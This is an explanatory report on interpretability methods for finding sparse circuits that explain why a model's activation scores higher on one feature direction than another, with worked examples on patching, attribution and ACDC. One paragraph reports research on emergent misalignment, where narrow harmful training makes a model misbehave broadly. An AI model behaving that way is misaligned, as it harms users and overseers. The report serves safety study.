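# Sparse circuits that explain the difference between two feature directions

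## What is a circuit for the difference between two directions?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such a network arrives at its predictions by studying the long lists of numbers it computes along the way. They have found that many properties of a text, such as its language or the grammatical number of its subject, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. They have also found that a fairly small set of a model's parts, called a circuit, can account for much of a given behaviour.

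A circuit for the difference between two directions is a small set of a model's parts that accounts for why its internal state lies further along one direction than another. For example, given a French direction and a Spanish direction, the circuit explains why the state is more French than Spanish, but leaves out much of what contributes to the French direction alone. No standard method goes by this name. Most of the relevant evidence comes from work on related contrasts between two possible next tokens, two prompts or two completions.

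### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer adds its output to that vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them adds the opposite.

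Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies some of the information at those tokens into the current token's residual stream. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the final word can copy information about "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so we can consider each head separately.

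An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It uses the token's vector to compute a larger set of numbers, called neurons (typically four per dimension of the residual stream), applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and adds the result back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. To do this, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is that token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

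### Directions and how to read them

The activation *h* is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token. A feature direction *u* is a vector in the same space that represents a property. The direction score, which is the dot product *u·h*, measures how strongly the property is present. If *h* = (2, 1) and *u* = (1, 0.5), the score is 2.5.

One way to get *u* is to train a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from labelled texts, fits a linear classifier that separates French from everything else, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. Another way, which takes less compute, is to subtract averages. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the direction is the average activation over inputs with the property minus the average over all inputs. This method misses any property that doesn't change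 the average activation.

Both methods need someone to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction, and nearly all the coefficients *f* are zero on any one input. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and coefficient, is called a latent. For example, OpenAI found a latent in GPT-4o that it described as a "misaligned persona" feature. An SAE uses one vector to detect a latent and another, *d*, to write it back into the activation. Either could serve as *u*, so researchers have to specify which one they use.

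The existence of a direction does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can recover a broad range of properties even from randomly initialised networks. They also cite research that found single neurons that respond to French text in models of different sizes. Switching off one such neuron raised the prediction error (the loss) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

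### Circuits and the tools for finding them

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subset of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The components can be whole attention heads and MLP layers or, at a finer grain, SAE latents. More than one circuit can fit this definition, so it is safer to speak of *a* circuit than of *the* circuit. They extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, varying only how common the tokens were, and found that circuits with different connections did the same job.

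Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with a fixed value, called the ablation value, and measuring how the output changes. The simplest choice is to set a head's output to zero. Another is to replace the output with its average over many sentences, which removes what varies between sentences and keeps what is constant. The choice of ablation value can change which circuit researchers find.

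Activation patching is a more selective version of the same idea. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher

1. runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations;
2. runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one part's activation with the saved one;
3. checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeats this for other parts.

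Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so parts that handle only these shared properties show no effect. The remaining parts depend on which landmark it is.

Patching every latent separately would take too many runs. Attribution instead estimates each latent's contribution, usually from gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as an activation changes. Suppose a score rises by 0.5 for each unit of some latent, and the latent is 4 on one prompt and 0 on another. Replacing the first value with the second would change the score by an estimated 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2.

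This is an estimate, and its accuracy is in some dispute. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that gradient methods yield causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found the gradient estimate accurate for SAE latents outside the earliest layers. But in one arm of *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), three attribution methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but corresponded poorly with the effects of real interventions. That study covered a single model, SAE, layer and task, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding, though it does mean that agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

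SAEs describe activations at one place in the model, whereas a circuit must also show how one activation leads to the next. For MLP layers, researchers use a transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates the layer's output from its input using sparsely active latents. For example, if an MLP layer turns "Nobel" followed by "Peace" into a push towards "Prize", a good transcoder might have one latent that becomes active on that pair and writes the "Prize" direction. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent also writes to several later layers. Researchers can use these latents as nodes in an attribution graph for a prompt, where the edges give each latent's direct contributions to other latents and to a target score.

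Finally there is faithfulness, the share of the full model's score that the circuit reproduces by itself. Marks and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m*(*M*) is the score of the full model, *m*(*C*) the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and *m*(∅) the score with everything ablated. If these are 4, 3.4 and 1, faithfulness is 2.4/3, or 0.8. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, circuits of about 100 nodes passed one half, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500. The comparison flatters the smaller circuits a little, because some of their nodes are SAE error terms, which hold whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

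### The question, stated exactly

Take two feature directions *u* and *v* at the same layer. Call *v*, the one to subtract, the reference direction. The contrast score is

*D* = *u·h* − *v·h*.

A contrastive circuit is a small set of model parts selected to account for *D*, the amount by which the score on *u* exceeds the score on *v*, whereas an ordinary circuit accounts only for the score on *u*, *u·h*.

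The two questions can have quite different answers. In an invented example, three parts together produce a score of 8 on *u* and 5 on *v*.

| Part | Adds to score on *u* | Adds to score on *v* | Adds to *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Part A produces most of *u* and B contributes some, but B and C are the parts that put *u* ahead of *v*. C doesn't affect *u*, so no circuit for *u* would include it.

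Patching with a second prompt is a different kind of contrast from *D*, though the two are easily confused. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that only establish that the answer is a country. This method applies the same score to two different inputs, whereas *D* is a score defined by subtraction and can be computed from a single prompt. A study can use both at once.

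A circuit for the difference is useful in practice because directions often look alike but have different effects. For instance, two latents might both respond to the colour green, while only one changes what the model writes. Shi and colleagues report an extreme case in which an SAE had 593 latents clustered around one prominent direction, yet interfering with that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. Separate circuits for two similar latents would probably share many parts, and the reader would have to search for the parts that differ.

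OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly bad material makes it misbehave broadly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) recount in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the earlier work began by selecting the latents whose activations differed most before and after the harmful training. A change in activation couldn't establish which latents mattered. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI therefore steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most, adding the latent's direction to the model's activations to see whether this would re-align it. The contrast here was between two models, but the difficulty is the same, because a visible difference may not be the one that matters.

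### The logit difference

Circuit research has used one such subtraction since at least 2022. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes the sentence about Mary and John, a task they called indirect object identification. Their main measure was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

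Each logit is a dot product with a stored token vector, so this measure is the score on a "Mary" direction minus the score on a "John" direction. The model rescales the final vector first, which complicates the arithmetic slightly. This report calls the measure a contrast score at the model's output, and the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified form a contrastive circuit for it. Some of those heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers also found heads that lower the correct name's logit. They got their ablation values by replacing the names with three random ones, so the study also involved a contrast between prompts.

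Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the subtraction is useful because it cancels the effect of any part that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a part, which responds to the fact that the next word should be a name, would still affect the probability of "Mary". They also caution that any contrast score can grow either because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost, so one should look at the two logits separately too.

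In the same year, Yin and Neubig (2022) used the same subtraction in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* to study which input words led a model to predict a target token instead of a chosen alternative, the foil. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) defines a word's contribution to the logit difference as its contribution to the target minus its contribution to the foil. Marks and colleagues later applied the approach to SAE latents, using scores such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) still uses the logit difference between names as the target when attributing behaviour to latents.

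All of these contrasts are measured at the model's output, where its vocabulary supplies the directions. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the score can also be internal, such as the activation of an SAE latent or the projection onto a probe. One could then subtract one internal score from another. This extrapolates from their advice, and the success of the logit difference does not guarantee that a difference between internal scores works as well in the middle of a model.

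### "Why this rather than that?"

Philosophers had the underlying idea well before anyone studied the internals of language models. Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that when people ask why something happened, they mean "why P rather than Q?", even if they leave Q unsaid. Suppose Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes the same point with someone who drinks water because he is thirsty, which doesn't explain why he didn't have tea.

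In *Making a Difference*, Lipton tries to specify what a good answer requires. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's proposal that it should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. For example, the invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford in 1979. His wish to be among friends does not explain it, because he had friends at both. The wish is like part A in the table above.

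Lipton objects that the proposal accepts causes that don't explain the choice. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and not a possible cause of his going to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton instead requires that the cause of one outcome have no counterpart for the other. He likens this to Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for what only the first case has.

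Lipton's objection also applies to neural networks. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score on *u* and a different head adds 3 to the score on *v*. Subtracting part by part lists both heads as large contributors to *D*, with opposite signs, although together, like the two invitations, they make no difference to it. Lipton also leaves open what an explanation needs when several differences contribute and some offset others. This is the usual situation in GPT-2 small, where some heads raise the score for "Mary" and others lower it.

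Philosophers disagree about whether *all* scientific explanation is contrastive. As Shan recounts in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, some hold that none of it is, and others that the dispute is merely linguistic. Using a contrastive circuit requires only that some questions are contrastive and that the choice of *v* is part of those questions.

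## What cancels when one direction is subtracted from another?

Subtraction removes whatever the two sides have in common, so what cancels depends on which two things a researcher compares. At least four comparisons are called "contrastive", and a part of the model that cancels in one can be the main finding in another.

### Four kinds of contrast

| Contrast | Example | What cancels |
|---|---|---|
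| Two directions on one input | "barking" rather than "crying" after "Can you stop the dog from" | Parts that raise both scores equally |
| One direction on two inputs | The "Rome" logit after "The Colosseum is in" and after "The Louvre is in" | Parts that do the same thing on both inputs |
| Two completions of one prompt | Good and bad advice in reply to the same question | Parts that raise both equally, but reliably only at the first token where the completions differ |
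| Two circuits found separately | Parts in a circuit for addition that are missing from a circuit for logic puzzles | Parts on both lists, however much they contribute to each task |

The dog example comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. Gradient methods that explain only why the model predicted "barking" often single out "from", because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". "Crying" fits equally well after "from", so when "crying" is the foil, the influence of "from" largely cancels and "dog" stands out. When the foil is "walking", "stop" stands out.

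When the contrast is between inputs, the second prompt determines what cancels. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss several possible second prompts for the sentence about Mary and John. If Mary hands over the drink in the second prompt, the names and their order stay the same, so parts of the model that only represent which names occur show no effect. If the second prompt has entirely new names, those parts show an effect too.

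When two completions of one prompt are compared, the first token gives a comparison between directions alone, and later tokens give a comparison between inputs as well. Suppose a model could answer a question about burns with "Run it under cool water" or "Put butter on it". The text before the first token is the same for both answers. A token's log probability is its logit minus a term that depends on all the logits. That term is the same for "Run" and "Put", so subtracting one log probability from the other cancels it and leaves the logit difference. From the second token on, the preceding text differs, so the term no longer cancels.

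Some researchers deliberately subtract twice. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not". For each prompt, they subtracted the logit of an answer that fits the plain prompt ("frog") from the logit of one that fits the negated prompt ("mammal"). On the negated prompts, this difference was positive only 45% to 58% of the time, which looks like guessing. But in 95% to 98% of pairs, it was higher with "not" than without.

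So the models did respond to "not", but something else often outweighed that response. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads in later layers that promote "frog" even on the negated prompt. When they stopped later-layer heads from moving information to the final token, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. A head that promotes "frog" equally on both prompts causes wrong answers, yet it would cancel in a comparison between the prompts and show up clearly only when the negated prompt is examined alone.

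### Why contributions subtract

The residual stream is a sum, so we can write the activation where *u* and *v* are measured as

*h* = *c*₀ + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + …,

where *c*₀ is the token's initial vector and each later *c* is the vector that one part of the model added. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so part *i* contributes *u·cᵢ* to the first score and *v·cᵢ* to the second. Its contribution to *D* is

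*u·cᵢ* − *v·cᵢ* = (*u* − *v*)·*cᵢ*.

A part's attribution to the difference equals its attribution to *u* minus its attribution to *v*. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* derives this rule for logits, after splitting each logit into what each MLP layer added and what each earlier token added through attention. Applying the rule to two directions in the middle of a model extends that derivation and requires both scores to come from the same input and layer.

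The right-hand side of the equation also shows that *D* is an ordinary score on a single direction, *u* − *v*. Zhou and colleagues use this form when they subtract the stored vector for "frog" from the one for "mammal" and measure how far each part pushes along the resulting direction.

Here is an invented example with three parts.

| Part | Adds to score on *u* | Adds to score on *v* | Adds to *D* |
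|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Only A and B remain after the subtraction, although the shared part supplies 80% of the score on *u*.

The cancellation depends on accurate measurements. If an estimate of the shared part's contribution to *u* were 5% too high, the subtraction would leave 0.4, which is large compared with a *D* of 1. The cancellation also depends on the scale of the reference direction, since doubling *v* would make the shared part's contribution to the difference 8 − 16 = −8.

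The subtraction rule holds for many methods even though transformers as a whole are not linear. Input erasure, for example, runs the model with and without a word and records how much each score changes. Both changes come from the same two runs, so the change in *D* is exactly the change in *u·h* minus the change in *v·h*. The rule also holds for patching, and for gradients, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

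The gradient norm, one of the methods Yin and Neubig adapted, breaks the rule. It adds up the absolute values of a gradient's entries. If the gradient is (3, 0) for the target and (0, 3) for the foil, each norm is 3 and subtracting them gives 0. But the gradient of the difference is (3, −3), which has a norm of 6. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so the result doesn't show whether a word favoured the target or the foil. That was one of their reasons for leaving this method out of their user study.

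### Subtracting two circuits

We can't find the circuit for the difference between *u* and *v* by finding a circuit for each and crossing out the parts they share. Those circuits list which parts are included, but not how much each part contributes.

Suppose each circuit keeps every part that adds at least 1 to its score. A part that adds 5 to *u* and 3 to *v* is in both circuits, so crossing out the shared parts removes it, even though it adds 2 to *D*, as much as part A in the table. Conversely, a part that adds 1.1 to *u* and 0.9 to *v* is only in the circuit for *u*, so it looks distinctive even though it adds just 0.2 to *D*.

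Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested what the leftover parts do. They extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models. They then split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to each task, and set each group to zero in turn. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive parts generally damaged the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was again the exception, because removing its exclusive parts eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

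Li and Subramani's tasks use different prompts, so the study doesn't directly test two directions on one input. It does show that the parts left after removing the shared ones aren't necessarily what makes a task distinctive. Li and Subramani suggest that these remaining parts either are noise from the attribution method or matter for the task but can't support it alone.

The choice of attribution method is a further problem. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits from two methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits from one of those methods for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A set difference between circuits from different methods could therefore reflect the methods more than the tasks.

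Circuits made of smaller units, such as individual neurons, are more specific to a task. Removing a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's, compared with 1 to 5 points for circuits made of heads and MLP layers. But typically only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's examples, so there was almost no stable circuit to subtract. Preliminary results for SAE latents in one model, Gemma-2-2B, were similar to those for neurons.

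Comparing finished circuits can still be informative if a researcher also tests what they do. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two routes to the answer, retrieval and a memorised mapping. A cue token at the start of the prompt selected the route. They used six models in which ablation had confirmed that the routes depend on different groups of parts. The circuits for the two routes had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and the retrieval circuits were about twice as large. Their main evidence was that the parts specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, rather than either of these figures.

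### Shared parts that don't cancel

In the three-part example the shared part cancels because it *adds* the same amount to both scores. A part that *multiplies* them behaves differently. Suppose

*D* = *g*(*a* − *b*), with *g* = 1, *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.

Here *g* is a gate that both scores depend on, such as the weight a head gives to an earlier token, while *a* and *b* are what the head would copy towards *u* and *v*. *D* is 2, but it falls to 0 if the gate is closed (*g* = 0).

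The subtraction rule still holds in this example. Closing the gate lowers the *u* score by 3 points and the *v* score by 1 point, so it lowers the difference by 3 − 1 = 2 points. A part that both scores use can contribute more to one than to the other.

The effects of removing each part separately do not add up to *D*. Removing *a* takes *D* from 2 to −1, removing *b* takes it to 3, and removing *g* takes it to 0. The three effects are therefore 3, −1 and 2, which sum to 4, although *D* is only 2. So there is no longer a single obvious way to divide *D* among the parts.

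Treating the gate as a constant restores the sum. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this in its attribution graphs. For each prompt, it freezes the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations at the values the model computed. In the example, *a* then gets 3, *b* gets −1 and the total is exactly 2. The gate gets no attribution, and the total doesn't reveal that it was left out.

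The rescaling, called normalisation, is also a gate. It roughly divides a vector by its size. A part that writes a large vector at right angles to both *u* and *v* adds nothing directly to either score, but if it doubles the size of the activation, it halves *D* after normalisation. An attribution that holds the size fixed misses this effect. On a single input, both scores have the same divisor, so normalisation can't change which is higher. Two inputs usually have different divisors, so a part's contributions may not cancel exactly even if it writes the same vector on both.

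Patching can find a gate only if the prompts differ in whether it is open. Suppose a second prompt has *g* = 0, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so that *D* = 0. Copying either *g* or *a* from this prompt into the original changes *D* from 2 to 0, so patching detects both. Patching in the other direction detects neither, because copying only *g* gives *D* = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 and copying only *a* gives *D* = 0 × (3 − 1) = 0.

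Heimersheim and Nanda recommend breaking parts one at a time when a result needs several of them at once, and restoring them one at a time when any one of them is enough. But if the gate is open on both prompts, copying its value from either prompt to the other changes nothing.

### Explaining where a head attends

How much a frozen gate matters depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where it matters a great deal. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but it doesn't explain the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

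A follow-up, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, tries to recover the missing step. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it might attend to. Their dot product is the attention score. A function called softmax then turns the scores for all positions into weights that add up to 1. Before the softmax the arithmetic is simple. If the query is a sum of latents' contributions, *q*₁ + *q*₂, and the key is *k*₁ + *k*₂, then

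score = *q*₁·*k*₁ + *q*₁·*k*₂ + *q*₂·*k*₁ + *q*₂·*k*₂.

Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one at each token. The full version also has terms for constant vectors and for whatever the SAE failed to capture. Ranking the pair terms shows which pairs made the head attend there. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, to show which heads' scores to look at.

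For the "Sally" prompt, the important heads' high scores came partly from names in general and partly from names of aunts and uncles. To check this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" latents from the keys of those heads. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Intervening on one head at a time could therefore understate how much each head matters.

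Another of their examples contrasts two prompts. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The latents on "banana" that fed into the two answers varied somewhat, but not in a way that explained the different outcomes. Different heads carried their influence, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it didn't. Raising a "red" latent and lowering a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Subtracting one list of latents from the other, with attention frozen, would have missed most of the explanation.

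The method explains attention scores, though, and the weights depend on how the scores compare across positions. With two positions, the weight on the first depends only on

*q·k*₁ − *q·k*₂ = *q*·(*k*₁ − *k*₂),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ now stand for the complete keys at the two positions. This is the same subtraction as before. A latent that raises both scores by 5 has no effect on the weights, yet it would come near the top of a list for either position. It follows that an explanation of attention should itself be contrastive. Kamath and colleagues do have the scores for every position, so one can look for such cases by hand, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important terms that steer a head away from other positions.

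The number of pairs is also a problem, because it grows with the square of the number of latents. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) also consider it crucial to finding circuits to explain why each head attends where it does, and they introduce a tracing method called ACC++ to address this.

### Which of the two scores moved?

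Because *D* rises equally whether *u* gains or *v* loses, a study that reports *D* should report both scores next to it.

In the negation study, a model could arrive at "mammal" by building a representation of "not an amphibian" and promoting animals that fit it, or by suppressing amphibians. Either would raise the logit difference. To tell them apart, Zhou and colleagues looked at which vocabulary tokens the middle-layer attention outputs promoted and suppressed most, and had another language model judge whether those tokens were related to the concept. They found evidence of promotion in more than 80% of examples and of suppression in more than 30%. They concluded that the models do both, but rely more on promotion.

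The criterion was lenient, since one related token among the top ten in any of several layers was enough. Suppression may also be harder to spot this way. When Zhou and colleagues inspected individual SAE latents, the tokens each latent suppressed most made little sense to a human reader. So the percentages are better evidence that both mechanisms exist than of how much each contributes.

*D* can rise even when a patch damages the model. In patching experiments the model often starts with a much higher logit for the wrong answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that anything that indiscriminately disrupts the model will then improve the logit difference. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 1 and the wrong one 5, so *D* = −4. A patch that halves both logits raises *D* to −2, even though the right answer's logit falls to 0.5.

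When both scores are reported, "up" and "down" need a zero point. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's output unchanged, so raising "Mary" by 2 is equivalent to lowering every other token by 2. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend centring the logits to average zero. A score on an internal direction has no such arbitrary offset, but whether a part raises it still depends on the ablation value. If a part adds 3 to *u* on this prompt and 4 on an average one, it raises the score compared with zero ablation and lowers it compared with mean ablation.

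## How is a sparse circuit fitted to a contrast?

To find a contrastive circuit, we have to decide for each part of the model whether to keep it or ablate it. A mask records these decisions. Its entry *zᵢ* is 1 if part *i* stays and 0 if it goes, so the part's activation becomes

*zᵢaᵢ* + (1 − *zᵢ*)*ãᵢ*,

where *aᵢ* is the value the model computes on the prompt and *ãᵢ* is the ablation value. The best mask minimises

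E[(*D*(*z*) − *D*(*M*))²] + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *zₙ*).

Here *D*(*M*) is the full model's contrast score on a prompt, *D*(*z*) is the score with the mask applied, and E is the average over prompts. The sum in brackets is the number of parts kept, out of *n*, and λ is the penalty for each part kept.

Suppose *D*(*M*) is 4, a circuit of 10 parts scores 3.8, and a circuit of 30 parts scores 4. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 for the small circuit and 0.30 for the large one, so we choose the small one. If λ is 0.001, the losses are 0.05 and 0.03, so we choose the large one. No single value of λ is correct, so it makes sense to try several.

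The objective squares the error on each prompt before averaging, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a circuit scores 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, its average error is 0, but its mean squared error is 4.

This objective adapts a more general one from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), which minimises any chosen measure of the difference between the circuit's output and the full model's, subject to a limit on circuit size. None of the studies below applies it to two feature directions in the middle of a model, and most use a logit difference at the output.

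A mask can also cover edges, the connections between parts. Removing an edge ablates what one part sends to one later part, while other later parts still receive it. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its heads and MLP layers, so there are about 2^32,000 possible masks. That is too many to try, so researchers have developed four kinds of shortcut.

### Removing edges one at a time

In 2023, researchers still found most circuits by hand, through long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this with an algorithm called ACDC:

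1. Start with the full model and go through its parts from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current part, replace what the edge carries with its value on a second prompt that lacks the behaviour.
3. If this makes the circuit's output worse by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.

By default, "worse" means a larger KL divergence from the full model's predictions. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

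To fit a contrast score instead, we only need to change step 3. Conmy and colleagues discuss three rules. We write *D* for the circuit's current score and *D*′ for its score without the edge.

| Aim | Remove the edge if |
|---|---|
| Keep *D* as high as possible | *D* − *D*′ < τ |
| Match the full model | \|*D*′ − *D*(*M*)\| − \|*D* − *D*(*M*)\| < τ |
| Avoid large changes | \|*D*′ − *D*\| < τ |

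The first rule discards every edge that lowers *D*, even if the effect is large. When ACDC used the logit difference on the task with Mary and John, it missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit. It found them with the KL divergence, but only at very small thresholds.

The second rule is closest to the objective above, but Conmy and colleagues found it unstable. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the known circuit. If an edge adds 1 to *D*, removing it when *D* is 5 brings *D* closer to 3.55, so the algorithm removes the edge. When *D* is 3, removing the same edge would move *D* further from 3.55, so the algorithm keeps it. The final circuit therefore depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the edges. The third rule did even worse than the first on this task.

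Conmy and colleagues recommend the KL divergence as the least flawed choice overall. The exception was a task in which a small attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Fitted to KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Fitted to KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
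| Fitted to the logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The circuit with 34 edges favours the wrong name, so a circuit fitted to the whole output distribution can get the sign of the contrast wrong. The two circuits differ in size as well as objective, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

ACDC can also miss redundant components. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to switch on the output. Removing the first head doesn't change the output, so ACDC discards it. The second head is then necessary, so the finished circuit contains only that one.

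Researchers looked for alternatives to ACDC mainly because it is slow, since it has to test every edge separately. Bhaskar and colleagues needed more than five hours to run it on GPT-2 small with 200 examples. CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger, has 3.9 million edges.

### Scoring every part with gradients

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The score of part *i* is

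*sᵢ* = (*ãᵢ* − *aᵢ*) · ∂*D*/∂*aᵢ*,

the change in the part's activation times the gradient. One run on each prompt supplies the activations. A single backward pass, which starts at *D* and works back through the layers, supplies the gradient for every part. The researcher then keeps the *k* parts with the largest scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges in the same way.

A part's attribution to *D* is its attribution to *u* minus its attribution to *v*, so we could also score the parts for *u* and *v* separately and then subtract. We must rank the parts after the subtraction because, with a cutoff of 1, a part that adds 0.8 to *u* and −0.8 to *v* would be in neither separate circuit, although it adds 1.6 to *D*.

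The estimates can be poor. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a result on the Python documentation task in which attribution explained only about 27% of the variance in the real patching effects. They add that EAP still recovers known circuits better than ACDC, because finding a good circuit depends more on ranking the effects correctly than on estimating their size.

One reason for the errors is saturation. A gradient describes a tiny change, while ablation is usually a large one. Suppose

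*D* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. As *a* goes from 0 to 1, *D* rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. If *a* is 3 on this prompt and 0 on the other, patching lowers *D* by 1. But the curve is flat at *a* = 3, so the gradient is 0 and the part gets a score of 0.

Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations, with a separate backward pass for each point. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the interval and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the score is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. With ten evenly spaced points, the score is −0.9 because only three of them fall where the gradient is 1.

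Averaging doesn't help with the two redundant heads if we vary one at a time, because the other keeps the output on and the slope is zero throughout. Integrated gradients were still a clear improvement. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was generally the strongest automated method on the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

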